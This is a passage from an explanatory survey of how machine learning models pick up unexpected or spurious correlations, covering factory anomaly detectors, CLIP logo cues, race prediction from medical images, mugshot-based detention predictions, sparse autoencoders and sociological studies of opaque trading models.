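Kauffmann and colleagues had raised the same concern about anomaly detectors in 2020. They tested three types of detector on factory pictures in which people had outlined every defect. They measured how well each heatmap matched the outlined area, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and subtracted the result from the detector's AUC. A large difference meant the detector recognised defective products while its heatmap highlighted other parts of the picture. For toothbrushes, a detector built on a deep network had an AUC of 0.96 but a heatmap match of only 0.20.

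This measure depends entirely on heatmaps and can give even a good one a low score. If a defect covers 100 pixels and a heatmap highlights only four of them, all equally strongly, the match, computed as a cosine similarity, is 4 / (√4 × √100) = 0.2, although every highlighted pixel belongs to the defect.

The later study added a test that does not need heatmaps. It used the simple squared-distance detector on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, five products on which the detector did well, with an average F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that were correct.

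The researchers then changed how a program shrank the camera's large pictures to fit the detector. The original method kept only one pixel from each small area, which left the picture grainy. The new method blended neighbouring pixels, which gave a smoother and better picture. The detector's F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

The reason is visible in the distance formula. For a new picture x and a stored picture u of a good product,

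‖x − u‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − uᵢ)² = Σₖ cₖ²

The first sum splits the score by pixel and the second by frequency, where cₖ is the strength of frequency k in the difference between the pictures. Every frequency has the same weight, so meaningless grain adds to the score just as a real defect does.

For example, a good product might differ from the nearest stored picture by 2 in its visible shapes and by 10 in its grain, for a score of 12. A defective product might differ by 8 and 10, for a score of 18, so a threshold of 15 separates the two. The new resizing method removes the grain from new pictures, while the stored ones keep theirs. If the grain in the two pictures was unrelated, the grain's contribution to the score falls by about half, to 5. The scores are now 7 and 13, both below the threshold, so the defective product passes inspection.

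In this example, a new threshold of 10 would solve the problem. Recalibrating might also have caught some of the defects missed in the study, since the researchers attribute the misses to lower scores. But a factory would first have to notice that something was wrong, and it might not think to check after its pictures had improved.

The power to which the detector raises each difference also affects its sensitivity to grain. Suppose one defective pixel differs by 10 and a hundred background pixels differ by 1 each. The second and third columns below show what the defect and the background would add to the score, and the last two show the F1 scores the researchers measured on the real pictures.

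| Power | Defect adds | Background adds | F1, old resizing | F1, new resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

A higher power makes a few large differences count for more than many small ones. The three versions were about equally good on the original pictures, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer the most robust one.

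A more sophisticated detector, PatchCore, had the same weakness. It passes small patches of a picture through a pre-trained network and scores the picture by its most unusual patch. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 overall and from 0.89 to 0.64 for toothbrushes, perhaps because smoothing made thin bent bristles too faint for the network to detect.

### Taking the cue out

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired only the truck and factory cases, where the evidence doesn't depend on heatmaps. Each feature map in an early layer of CLIP records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. The team removed the maps that responded most strongly to text and measured the accuracy on trucks again.

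| Feature maps removed | Original pictures (%) | Logo on all pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps made up for the whole loss without reducing accuracy, while removing twenty damaged the model. For the factory detectors, the researchers blurred every picture in both training and use so that grain could no longer affect the score. With the new resizing method, blurring raised the simple detector's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.93 and PatchCore's from 0.85 to 0.96, better than either had done on the original pictures. But blurring might also hide hairline cracks.

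The 2020 study had used a different remedy, averaging the scores of its three detectors so that their weaknesses might cancel out. This reduced the mismatch between detection and heatmaps, but the deep detector alone still had a higher AUC.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the unsupervised model itself, because otherwise everyone who builds on it has to find and fix the same fault. This makes sense for a factory detector, which is used for one task. It is harder to justify for a general model such as CLIP, because sorting photographs of shop signs requires the same features that hurt the classification of trucks.

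The alternative is to correct only the classifier built on the shared model. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, did this for a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars using embeddings from DINOv3, a recent image model. They changed an embedding along one direction at a time, converted the result back into a picture, and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. Forty such changes came from a direction that corresponded to a view down a receding railway track, which has nothing to do with the type of car. Retraining the classifier with the edited pictures raised its average accuracy across combinations of car type and track from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the errors. This method tests the cue by changing it and needs no heatmap, but a generated picture may differ from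 the original in unintended ways too.

### The learning method or the data

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning come more from the learning method than from the data. The factory case is the strongest support for this. The distance formula weights all frequencies equally regardless of the pictures, so collecting more pictures of good products would not make the detector ignore grain. Changing the power in the formula or adding a blur made the detector more robust with the same products.

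The evidence from the photographs is less clear. CLIP used the logo and the other two models did not, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Cropping is a good explanation, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model with different crops. In the X-ray case, the data were clearly part of the problem, because nearly all the negative examples came from one hospital.

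It seems that the method determines which cues are prominent in an embedding, and the data determine whether those cues happen to correlate with the right answer. For example, a prominent logo does no harm if every type of truck has one.

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) compared six pathology models, which turn pictures of tissue into embeddings, on four cancer data sets, using slides from two hospitals in each. The study trained classifiers on sets of equal size in which the link between hospital and diagnosis ranged from none to the strongest possible. Accuracy on test slides, which had no such link, generally fell as the link in the training data grew stronger, so the classifiers had learned to use traces of the hospital, such as its staining or scanner.

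The models still differed when given identical slides. The two trained on both images and text encoded the hospital less than the four trained on images alone. One of the two, CONCH, averaged 85% accuracy across all strengths of the link and all data sets, using the better of two ways to combine a slide's patches. The lowest average with that method was 67%, for KAIKO. Part of this gap may reflect better general accuracy rather than robustness. The other model trained with text, KEEP, averaged only 55% on slides of lymph nodes, where guessing would give 50%.

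Learning from text seems to have made CLIP more dependent on logos but pathology models less dependent on hospital-specific features. A likely reason is that models trained on captions learn to notice whatever the captions describe. Internet captions include names and brands, while pathology captions mostly describe disease. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) also attributes hospital-specific features to self-supervised training without guidance from medical knowledge, and finds them less harmful in a model trained with text.

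The amount of training data may matter too. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 pathology models and found a correlation of 0.69 between training set size and robustness to hospital differences. None of the 20 was fully robust. Models with more training data tend to differ in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't show that more data would fix a given model.

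Hospital traces have also been harder to remove than logos or grain. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a standard correction that shifts and rescales the embeddings from each hospital to make them more alike. ComBat lowered the combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 settings. It raised CONCH's score by nearly 8 points in one setting but lowered it by about 4 on a set of breast cancer slides, probably because it removed useful information along with the hospital traces.

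### A diagnosis from silence

Many researchers hope to detect illnesses such as Parkinson's disease or depression from voice recordings. Jouaiti and Ma describe an awkward result in which Liu and colleagues detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of recordings from a well-known collection. Jouaiti and Ma looked for similar problems in five other collections by training separate classifiers on the full recordings, on the first second of each recording, and on the parts without speech. In two of the collections, about 85% of the recordings had no speech in the first second.

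Some of the classifiers used standard acoustic measurements, and others used embeddings from wav2vec 2.0, a pre-trained speech model. These are the F1 scores with the embeddings, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size:

| Collection | What the classifier predicted | Full recording | First second | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
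| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

These results do not depend on any explanation method, because removing the speech changes the input itself. Classifiers did as well on silence as on speech in the first three collections, but much worse on silence in MDVR-KCL. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set of a fifth of them contains three people. The three depression classifiers scored equally, but they may all have learned very little. About 76% of the participants were not depressed, so a classifier that always output "not depressed" would score about 0.66 if the test group had the same mix.

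A good score on silence also shows only that a cue is available, not that a classifier given the full recording would use it. Jouaiti and Ma came closer to testing this by training classifiers on the first second and applying them to full recordings. Using acoustic measurements, these classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.84, broadly similar to classifiers trained on full recordings.

Shapley values for TORGO ranked loudness highest, which is a plausible false cue because it depends on the microphone and the recording level. But after the loudness of the recordings was equalised, the classifiers did as well as before, with an F1 score of 0.83 on full recordings and 0.92 on silence, and other features ranked highest. The classifiers therefore did not need the cue that the explanation had identified. Filtering out background noise lowered the score on silence from 0.90 to 0.74 but left the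 score on full recordings about the same.

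## Scientific cases in which a model found an unexpected correlation

An unexpected correlation can be a discovery, or it can have no medical value, like the printed marks on the COVID-19 X-rays. A model's accuracy doesn't show which it is. Researchers have to work out what the correlation is and then test it without relying on the model.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image models to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC for identifying one racial group was 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the same collection as the training data, 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from other hospitals, and 0.81 on mammograms.

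The team tested the obvious explanations in two ways. They tried to predict race from a suspected cause alone, without the image, and they removed a suspected cause from the images to see whether the image model could still predict race.

| Suspected cause | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from them alone | 0.61 |
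| Diagnoses | Predict race from them alone | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build | Predict race from all of them | 0.65 at most |
| Diagnoses | Use only X-rays with no finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the X-rays | 0.945 to 0.96 |

These results rule out the causes only as hospitals record them. Body mass index, for example, is a single number, whereas an X-ray shows how a body is built. The researchers also acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible after clipping. A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, but the article's main text does not discuss the drop.

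The team then tried to trace the signal to one part of the image and could not. In most cases, models did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. When the team covered the regions that heatmaps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or more. Models even worked on images filtered to leave only detail so fine that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues call the heatmaps "non-contributory". A heatmap shows where a signal is, so it is of little use when the signal is nearly everywhere.

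### What later work traced to the camera and the body

Gichoya and colleagues argued that their models did not depend on local differences in how hospitals take X-rays, because the models also worked in other hospitals. But a model that relied on a habit hospitals share would also work in other hospitals. For example, staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed, with the beam entering from the front, while patients who can stand usually have it enter from behind. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work by Lotter that identified such recording conditions as a major contributor to race detection.

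The direction of the beam cannot be the whole explanation, though. If hospitals took 60% of one group's X-rays from the front and 40% of another's, predicting the group from direction alone would give an AUC of 0.60. An AUC of 0.97 would require the two percentages to be 94 points apart.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded the structure of each image and counted only how often each shade of grey occurred. A model could still identify self-reported race from these counts. This explains why cropping and blurring did not remove the signal. It does not explain where the signal comes from, because the shades of grey depend on both the machine's settings and the patient's body.

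Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to describe the visual differences that affected a classifier's prediction of whether a patient was Black. They trained an image generator together with the classifier, changed one generator setting at a time, and kept the changes that moved the prediction most. They then showed the resulting pairs of X-rays to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers. The predicted probability that a patient was Black rose when the bones stood out more and fell when the upper lungs were larger or the collarbones sat higher.

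The panel could describe these changes but had trouble explaining them. High collarbones suggested an X-ray taken in bed. The panel expected such X-rays to be more common among Black patients, who are admitted to hospital more often, so high collarbones should have raised the prediction that a patient was Black. They later noticed that this dataset had relatively more White patients among the X-rays taken from the front. This may be the explanation, but nobody tested it. The bone finding is also hard to reconcile with the clipping experiment, unless models use bone when it is visible but can predict without it.

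*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to describe how two sets of X-rays differ. Shen and colleagues compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White with those it had labelled Asian. The descriptions mostly concerned medical devices, such as the position of a breathing tube, and how normal the lungs looked. They conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors, which is more than their evidence supports. The classifier was only about 75% accurate, and on test cases with known answers RadDiff's first description scored 47%. They also did not edit the devices out of the images to see whether the classifier changed its answer, so the classifier may not have used the differences that RadDiff described.

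The information that lets a model predict race also varies with the type of image. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) split brain scans into a version that kept the anatomy and a list of numbers that mainly recorded the scanner settings. They then used the full scans and each of the two parts to predict whether patients were Black or White. Across three collections of scans, accuracy averaged over the two groups was 91% from the full scans, 93% from the anatomy and 68% from the scanner information, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, the anatomy still gave 82% to 99%, while the scanner information gave 60% or less in five of six pairings.

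The separation was incomplete, since the anatomical version still revealed a good deal about which scanner had been used. But the scanner traces stopped being predictive in a new collection, so they cannot explain the predictions that still worked there. The case for anatomy in brain scans is therefore fairly strong. Anatomical differences need not come from ancestry, however. Lang and colleagues' panel pointed out that nutrition and environment can affect bone density. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that race prediction was less accurate, generalized poorly between institutions, and seemed to rely on known confounders.

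After five years, then, researchers have several partial causes for chest X-rays and no complete account.

### Does a diagnosis depend on it?

A model that can learn to recognise race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. In *Reading Race* (2021), an early version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues froze a model trained to detect disease and trained a small classifier to predict race from the model's internal representation. The classifier's AUC for Black patients was 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test on a model trained with precautions such as using only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, and got 0.64.

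They also cropped the X-rays to a box around the lungs. In X-rays from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely changed diagnostic accuracy. In X-rays from the original hospital, it did not change the AUC for race. The effect is modest, given that the signal seems to be spread over the whole image.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a chest X-ray model missed disease more often in groups such as Black and female patients, and that it encoded race far more accurately than radiologists could identify it. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, give a reason for caution about treating these two findings as cause and effect.

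Suppose a model gives two healthy patients in one group scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two sick patients 0.6 and 0.8. In another group, every score is 0.2 higher. The model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one in both groups, so the AUC is 1 in each. But with a shared threshold of 0.5, it flags no healthy patients in the first group and one of the two in the second.

Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern in real chest X-ray models. They compared racial groups within each of two hospitals, and none of the 117 models showed a statistically significant difference in AUC. False alarms differed significantly in 107 models in one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models in the other, typically by 6. The pattern also appeared when they built the classifier on a network with random, untrained weights. The gap therefore doesn't require a network that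 learned to recognise race during pre-training, though the classifier could still pick up racial differences in the random features. A hospital can check the threshold before anyone has explained how the model recognises race.

### Faces and detention

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to train a neural network to predict this decision from the mugshot alone. Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. By comparison, the gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

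The defendant's face accounted for up to half of the variation in judges' decisions that the researchers could predict. Race and other demographic features did not explain this, nor did facial traits that psychologists already study, such as apparent trustworthiness.

To find out what, they trained a generator that turns a list of numbers *z* into a realistic face G(z). If p is the network's predicted chance of detention, a small step

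z′ = z + η ∇p(G(z))

changes the numbers in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, where η is the size of the step. Repeating the step gives a second face that resembles the first but has a higher predicted risk. The generator matters because changing the pixels directly could raise the prediction with specks that no person would notice. Changing the generator's numbers tends to produce another believable face.

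The researchers then showed such pairs to people and asked them to guess which face had the higher predicted risk. After some practice with feedback, participants described the difference in their own words. Many said the lower-risk face looked better groomed.

At this point the description was only a guess about the network, as it was for Lang's panel. To test it, Ludwig and Mullainathan had other participants rate real mugshots for grooming, without reference to the network, and compared the ratings with judges' decisions. Judges were less likely to detain well-groomed defendants. The researchers then generated new pairs of faces that differed in predicted risk but not in grooming. Participants noticed that the lower-risk faces were heavier or fuller, and in the real cases judges were also less likely to detain defendants with such faces.

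The last step makes the result much less dependent on the explanation method, because the ratings and the judges' decisions came from real mugshots, even if the generator had distorted what the network responds to. Neither people without legal training nor practitioners had named these traits beforehand, so the procedure seems to have found something new.

The study did not establish why judges decide as they do. A poorly groomed defendant may be homeless or have been arrested after a bad night, and the judge may be responding to those circumstances rather than to the face. The method can also find only traits that participants can name. The two traits explain only part of the network's signal, and some of the rest may be a combination of small differences that nobody would think to name.

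### Danish lives as sequences

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) applied the methods of language models to the Danish population registers, which record jobs, income, addresses and diagnoses, often to the day. The researchers turned each event into a short sequence of codes, such as an occupation, an income bracket and a municipality, and put each person's events in chronological order. Their model, life2vec, first learned to fill in hidden codes and to recognise when events were out of order.

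The researchers then trained life2vec further to make particular predictions. One was whether a person aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years. For the mortality prediction, life2vec scored 0.41 on a corrected correlation measure, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and it did better than the other models they tried. They also trained it to predict answers to a personality questionnaire about extraversion.

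The researchers could interpret the model's embeddings of codes and its representations of whole people fairly well. Codes with related meanings had similar embeddings, so diagnoses lay near related diagnoses and income brackets were roughly in order, although the model had only seen them as arbitrary symbols. For the representations of whole people, the researchers used TCAV, which tests concepts the user chooses. A high income or a managerial job moved the prediction towards survival, while being male or having a mental health diagnosis moved it towards death.

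These findings make life2vec more credible because they agree with what social scientists and doctors already knew. But they explain little of its advantage over the simpler models, which also had access to income, sex and diagnoses. That advantage must come from something more, perhaps the order or combination of events. TCAV can only test for concepts that someone has already thought of.

The researchers also could not interpret the individual numbers that represent a person. These numbers depend on the prediction task, so a person's representation for mortality differs from the one for extraversion, and neither is a general summary of their life. The associations are also not causal. Promoting someone to manager would not necessarily lengthen their life, since healthier people may be more likely to become managers.

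### Turning embeddings into statements

A sparse autoencoder looks for readable parts in a representation without a list of concepts to start from. It learns a large collection of directions, called units, and rebuilds each embedding from a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Here x is the embedding, b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of unit *j*, and zⱼ is how strongly that unit is active. Training makes the rebuilt embedding as close as possible to the original while keeping most of the zⱼ at zero.

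For example, the embedding (3,4) can be rebuilt exactly by adding 3 times a unit with direction (1,0) and 4 times a unit with direction (0,1). It also equals 5 times a third unit with direction (0.6,0.8). Training a sparse autoencoder favors the second option because it needs only one active unit. This example has three units in two dimensions, and sparse autoencoders usually have more units than dimensions. Researchers suspect that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a way to separate them.

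*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for suggesting what in a text predicts an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts, then selects the units whose activity predicts the outcome. A language model then compares texts that activate a unit with texts that don't and writes a description of the unit, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

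The description becomes a hypothesis that headlines mentioning surprise get more or fewer clicks. To test it, a language model marks whether the description applies to each headline in a separate set, and a statistical test compares the marks with the clicks. This test does not use the units, just as the network was not used when people rated real mugshots. A description can therefore predict clicks even if it is wrong about the unit, or fail to predict them even if it is accurate.

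Movva and colleagues compared the method with others on artificial data where they knew the right hypotheses, and its F1 score for recovering them was at least 0.06 higher. On real data it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the others. It also suggested new patterns in two well-studied collections, online headlines and speeches in the US Congress. These patterns are still correlations, so changing the text might not change the outcome. A surprising headline may get clicks because the story is surprising, in which case adding "shocking" to the headline of a dull story wouldn't help.

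### Units that change and descriptions that only identify

The units a sparse autoencoder finds can vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large autoencoders on the same part of a language model and changed only the random seed. In one comparison, the runs shared only about 30% of their units. One run might have separate units for surprise and for celebrities, while another has a single unit for surprising news about celebrities. Both can rebuild the embeddings well, so the training score is no reason to prefer either.

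This is a serious problem for someone who wants a list of the concepts a model uses. It matters less for HypotheSAEs, because a statement that predicts clicks in new data is useful whichever run produced it. But another run might produce different statements, so a pattern's absence from one run's statements is poor evidence that it is absent from the data.

The way people inspect units can also hide important differences between models. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, compared two versions of a small model that recognises handwritten digits, one 94% accurate and the other 98%. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods failed to show what the better version had learned. Researchers usually look at the images that activate a unit most, and these tend to be clear examples that both versions handle well, whereas the versions differed on the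 ambiguous digits.

Naming a unit adds another source of error, because training doesn't require units to be interpretable. Šekrst and Geld point out that the usual check tests only whether a description predicts when the unit is active. If surprising headlines usually end in an exclamation mark, the label "surprise" may pass this check for a unit that responds to punctuation. The mistake shows up only when surprise and exclamation marks don't occur together, such as in a set of surprising headlines without exclamation marks.

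Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, use English itself as the code. One copy of a language model turns an internal state of that model, a long list of numbers, into a few short phrases. A second copy turns the phrases back into numbers, and training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. The score is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean state)

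If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that this score measures whether the phrases identify the state, and a phrase can do that without describing it correctly, just as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its argument. The phrases' fluent English is not evidence of accuracy either, because the training starts from written summaries and penalises straying from their style.

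Anthropic also tested some descriptions by editing them. Before the model finished a rhyming couplet, the description of its state included a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both descriptions to numbers, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the state affects the choice of rhyme.

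An intervention is weaker evidence for descriptions of beliefs. If the phrases describe the model as thinking that someone is testing it, the underlying state might represent only that the prompt looks artificial. Changing that state could have the same effect on the model's behaviour under either reading. Šekrst and Geld's objection therefore seems right about unsupported descriptions, but an intervention can support some descriptions. To separate the two readings, researchers would need prompts that look artificial but aren't tests, and tests that look natural.

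### Validating a discovery made without labels

Without labels, there is often no agreed account of what chance alone would produce, so unsupervised discoveries need their own checks. Chang and colleagues recommend planning these checks before the analysis begins. The question also has to be testable. "Which features go with vulnerability?" can be tested only once someone defines vulnerability as something measurable, such as time to death.

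Their next step is to set some data aside at random before cleaning or exploring any of it. Otherwise the held-out cases can influence which outliers the analyst removes or which features the analyst keeps, and the final test is no longer independent. Ludwig and Mullainathan kept a "lock-box" of cases that they did not touch while developing their procedure. This guards against researchers revising a hypothesis until it happens to fit, a kind of overfitting that ordinary test sets miss.

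Held-out data are also not enough when a method produces many hypotheses. If 100 false hypotheses each have a 5% chance of passing a test, about five will pass. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of hypotheses, so each would need a p-value of at most 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. This makes false discoveries rare, but it also misses some weak patterns that are real.

Repeating the analysis with other methods and settings is still necessary to check stability, even when held-out data are used. Chang and colleagues warn against choosing settings on the basis that their results agree with existing knowledge. This biases any analysis, and it is especially damaging here because it filters out the unexpected findings that the method is supposed to provide. For sparse autoencoders, a stability check would include several random seeds, and a statement that appears in most runs deserves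 more confidence than one that appears once. For clusters, the standard has to be looser because more than one grouping of the same data can be reasonable.

Some methods make the checks difficult. Standard t-SNE, for instance, has no rule for placing a new case on an existing map, so an analyst cannot simply add the held-out data to it.

Chang and colleagues also suggest using similar data from another source as a test set. A more informative test of the race classifiers would compare patients who had the same type of X-ray on the same machine, since data from a second hospital with the same practices would not be enough. For the mugshots, records from another county would show whether judges there make similar decisions, but separating the effect of grooming from the circumstances that go with it would take an experiment that pairs the same case file with either a well-groomed or a poorly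 groomed picture of the same person.

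## Sociological studies of opaque models and the people who build them

Computer scientists usually interpret an output by tracing it back to the correlations the finished model uses. Sociologists more often study the analysts who prepare a model's data, the managers who approve the model and the people it scores. They watch these people at work, interview them and read what they publish. Several conclude that part of the explanation for an output lies outside the model, so no method for inspecting the model could find it.

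### Human choices in a model without labels

Bechmann and Bowker (2019), in *Unsupervised by any other name*, recorded the decisions that people in their own laboratory made while applying two standard models to Facebook data. They used a topic model to find out what subjects people were seeing in their news feeds, and an image classifier to predict whether a man or a woman had uploaded a picture, using ordinary pictures rather than portraits.

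The topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), is unsupervised. It treats each text as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of word probabilities. For example, a post might be 70% a topic in which "goal" and "match" are likely words, and 30% a topic in which "ticket" and "train" are. The fitting procedure searches for the topics and mixtures that best account for the texts. But someone has to choose the number of topics beforehand and name the resulting word lists afterward.

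Bechmann and Bowker found human choices at five steps, counting both models together. People often went back to an earlier step when they did not like a result.

| Step | Choices |
|---|---|
| Defining the task | How many topics to look for; whether to favour frequent patterns over rare ones; which categories to predict (here only "male" and "female") |
| Collecting data | Which data to ignore as meaningless; how to balance the sample; whether to look beyond social media users |
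| Choosing a model | What makes a cluster "meaningful"; whether to use a pre-trained model with undocumented biases |
| Preparing data | Whether to translate everything into one language; how much image detail to keep; whether to drop people who post very little or very much |
| Training and use | How to interpret the topics; which wrong predictions call for a new category and retraining |

Such choices can decide which groups appear in the result. Suppose 1% of the posts are about a minority's religious festival. A model with ten topics would probably merge them into a general topic about holidays, but one with a hundred might give them their own. If the analyst translated every post into one language before fitting the model, the translation may have removed the words that set these posts apart.

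Cleaning can have a similar effect on anomaly detection. Bechmann and Bowker cite Walford's research on environmental sensors in the Brazilian rainforest, where routine cleaning discards any reading outside a permitted range. A later search of that database for anomalies would miss the most extreme ones.

Bechmann and Bowker conclude that a seemingly unsupervised model becomes "extremely supervised" in practice. This stretches the usual meaning of "supervised", since nobody gave the model a right answer for any text. The narrower claim, that people's expectations enter at every step, is well supported. But Bechmann and Bowker offer the two cases as illustrations and do not report how the topics changed under other choices, so it is unclear how much each choice mattered. Repeating the analysis with other settings, as Chang and colleagues recommend, would measure this. However, analysts can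 only vary the choices they notice, and a written record helps them notice more.

Bechmann and Bowker also warn against leaving out categories such as race, gender or income in the hope of being fair. Without them, nobody can check whether the groups a model forms match those categories.

### Finance firms and models they cannot explain

*The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk. One of its cases is an unsupervised model at a large European clearing bank. A clearing bank settles trades between buyers and sellers, lends clients money to trade with, and asks for collateral in case they lose the money.

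The bank's risk team already used a statistical model to estimate the worst loss a client was likely to make by the next day. That model assumes fairly normal conditions and would not detect a client's trading program going wrong. So the team built a neural network to flag unusual patterns in the transactions, which numbered about four million a day on the local exchange alone. The head of the team gave the example of a client who normally trades every fifteen minutes and suddenly sends ten thousand transactions in a second. The team would then phone the client to ask whether something was wrong or the strategy had changed.

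The phone call provides information that the model cannot, because only the client knows whether the anomaly came from a faulty program or a deliberate change of strategy. An attribution might show that the number of trades had raised the anomaly score, but it would be the same in both cases.

Hansen and Borch describe the detector as absorbing uncertainty, an idea they take from the organisation theorists March and Simon. When an employee condenses many questionnaires into a table, colleagues get the conclusions without the evidence and have to trust whoever made the table. The detector similarly condenses millions of trades into a few warnings. This reduces the bank's uncertainty about its clients but adds uncertainty about how the network arrives at its warnings, which Hansen and Borch call "critical model uncertainty".

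Senior managers at a large British hedge fund refused to trade on a model because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. A quantitative analyst there said it was the best model the team had ever built and had done well when tested on ten years of past data. An analyst at an American fund expected simple linear models to survive because traders do not put money on models they cannot follow, and because it is hard to foresee how a network with ten or more layers would behave in a crisis.

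The managers have a statistical reason to be cautious. If a worthless strategy has an even chance of making money each year, about one in 1,024 such strategies will make money ten years in a row, so a firm that tries several thousand will probably find a few. Twelve of the 45 machine learning practitioners talked about this danger of overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in past data. An explanation can help if it links the profit to something likely to last. But the interviews do not show how explained and unexplained models later performed, so it remains unclear whether refusing opaque models saves money.

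Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied a firm that traded with a deep neural network and wanted to explain its predictions. They found that explaining was a form of interaction between people and machine, which involved both treating the machine as like a human (anthropomorphism) and treating humans as like a machine (technomorphism). They compared this interaction to companionship between species. An engineer might worry about the anthropomorphism, because an account of what a network is "trying" to do can fit all its past trades and still fail to predict the next one.

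Borch, in *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, uses 213 interviews to compare machine learning trading systems with older ones. In the older systems, programmers write the trading rules, so somebody in the firm knows what they are and why they were chosen. A machine learning model generates its own rules, and the firm may know neither. This lack of knowledge is riskiest when markets change dramatically. A principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates decisions to an agent who knows more than they do. A fund manager can ask a human trader for reasons, but can get them from a neural network only if someone builds a method to extract them.

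Borch's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) describes firms that build "trading automatons", semi-independent systems that learn from markets and act on their own, and that can be opaque even to their designers. The book draws on more than ten years of fieldwork and over 200 interviews, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026), where Borch is a professor. It is consistent with the story of the rejected model, since Hansen and Borch had already met a smaller number of firms that were fully committed to complex models. Such interviews are good at revealing why firms accept or reject complex models, but they cannot show how many firms do either.

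### Accuracy without an explanation

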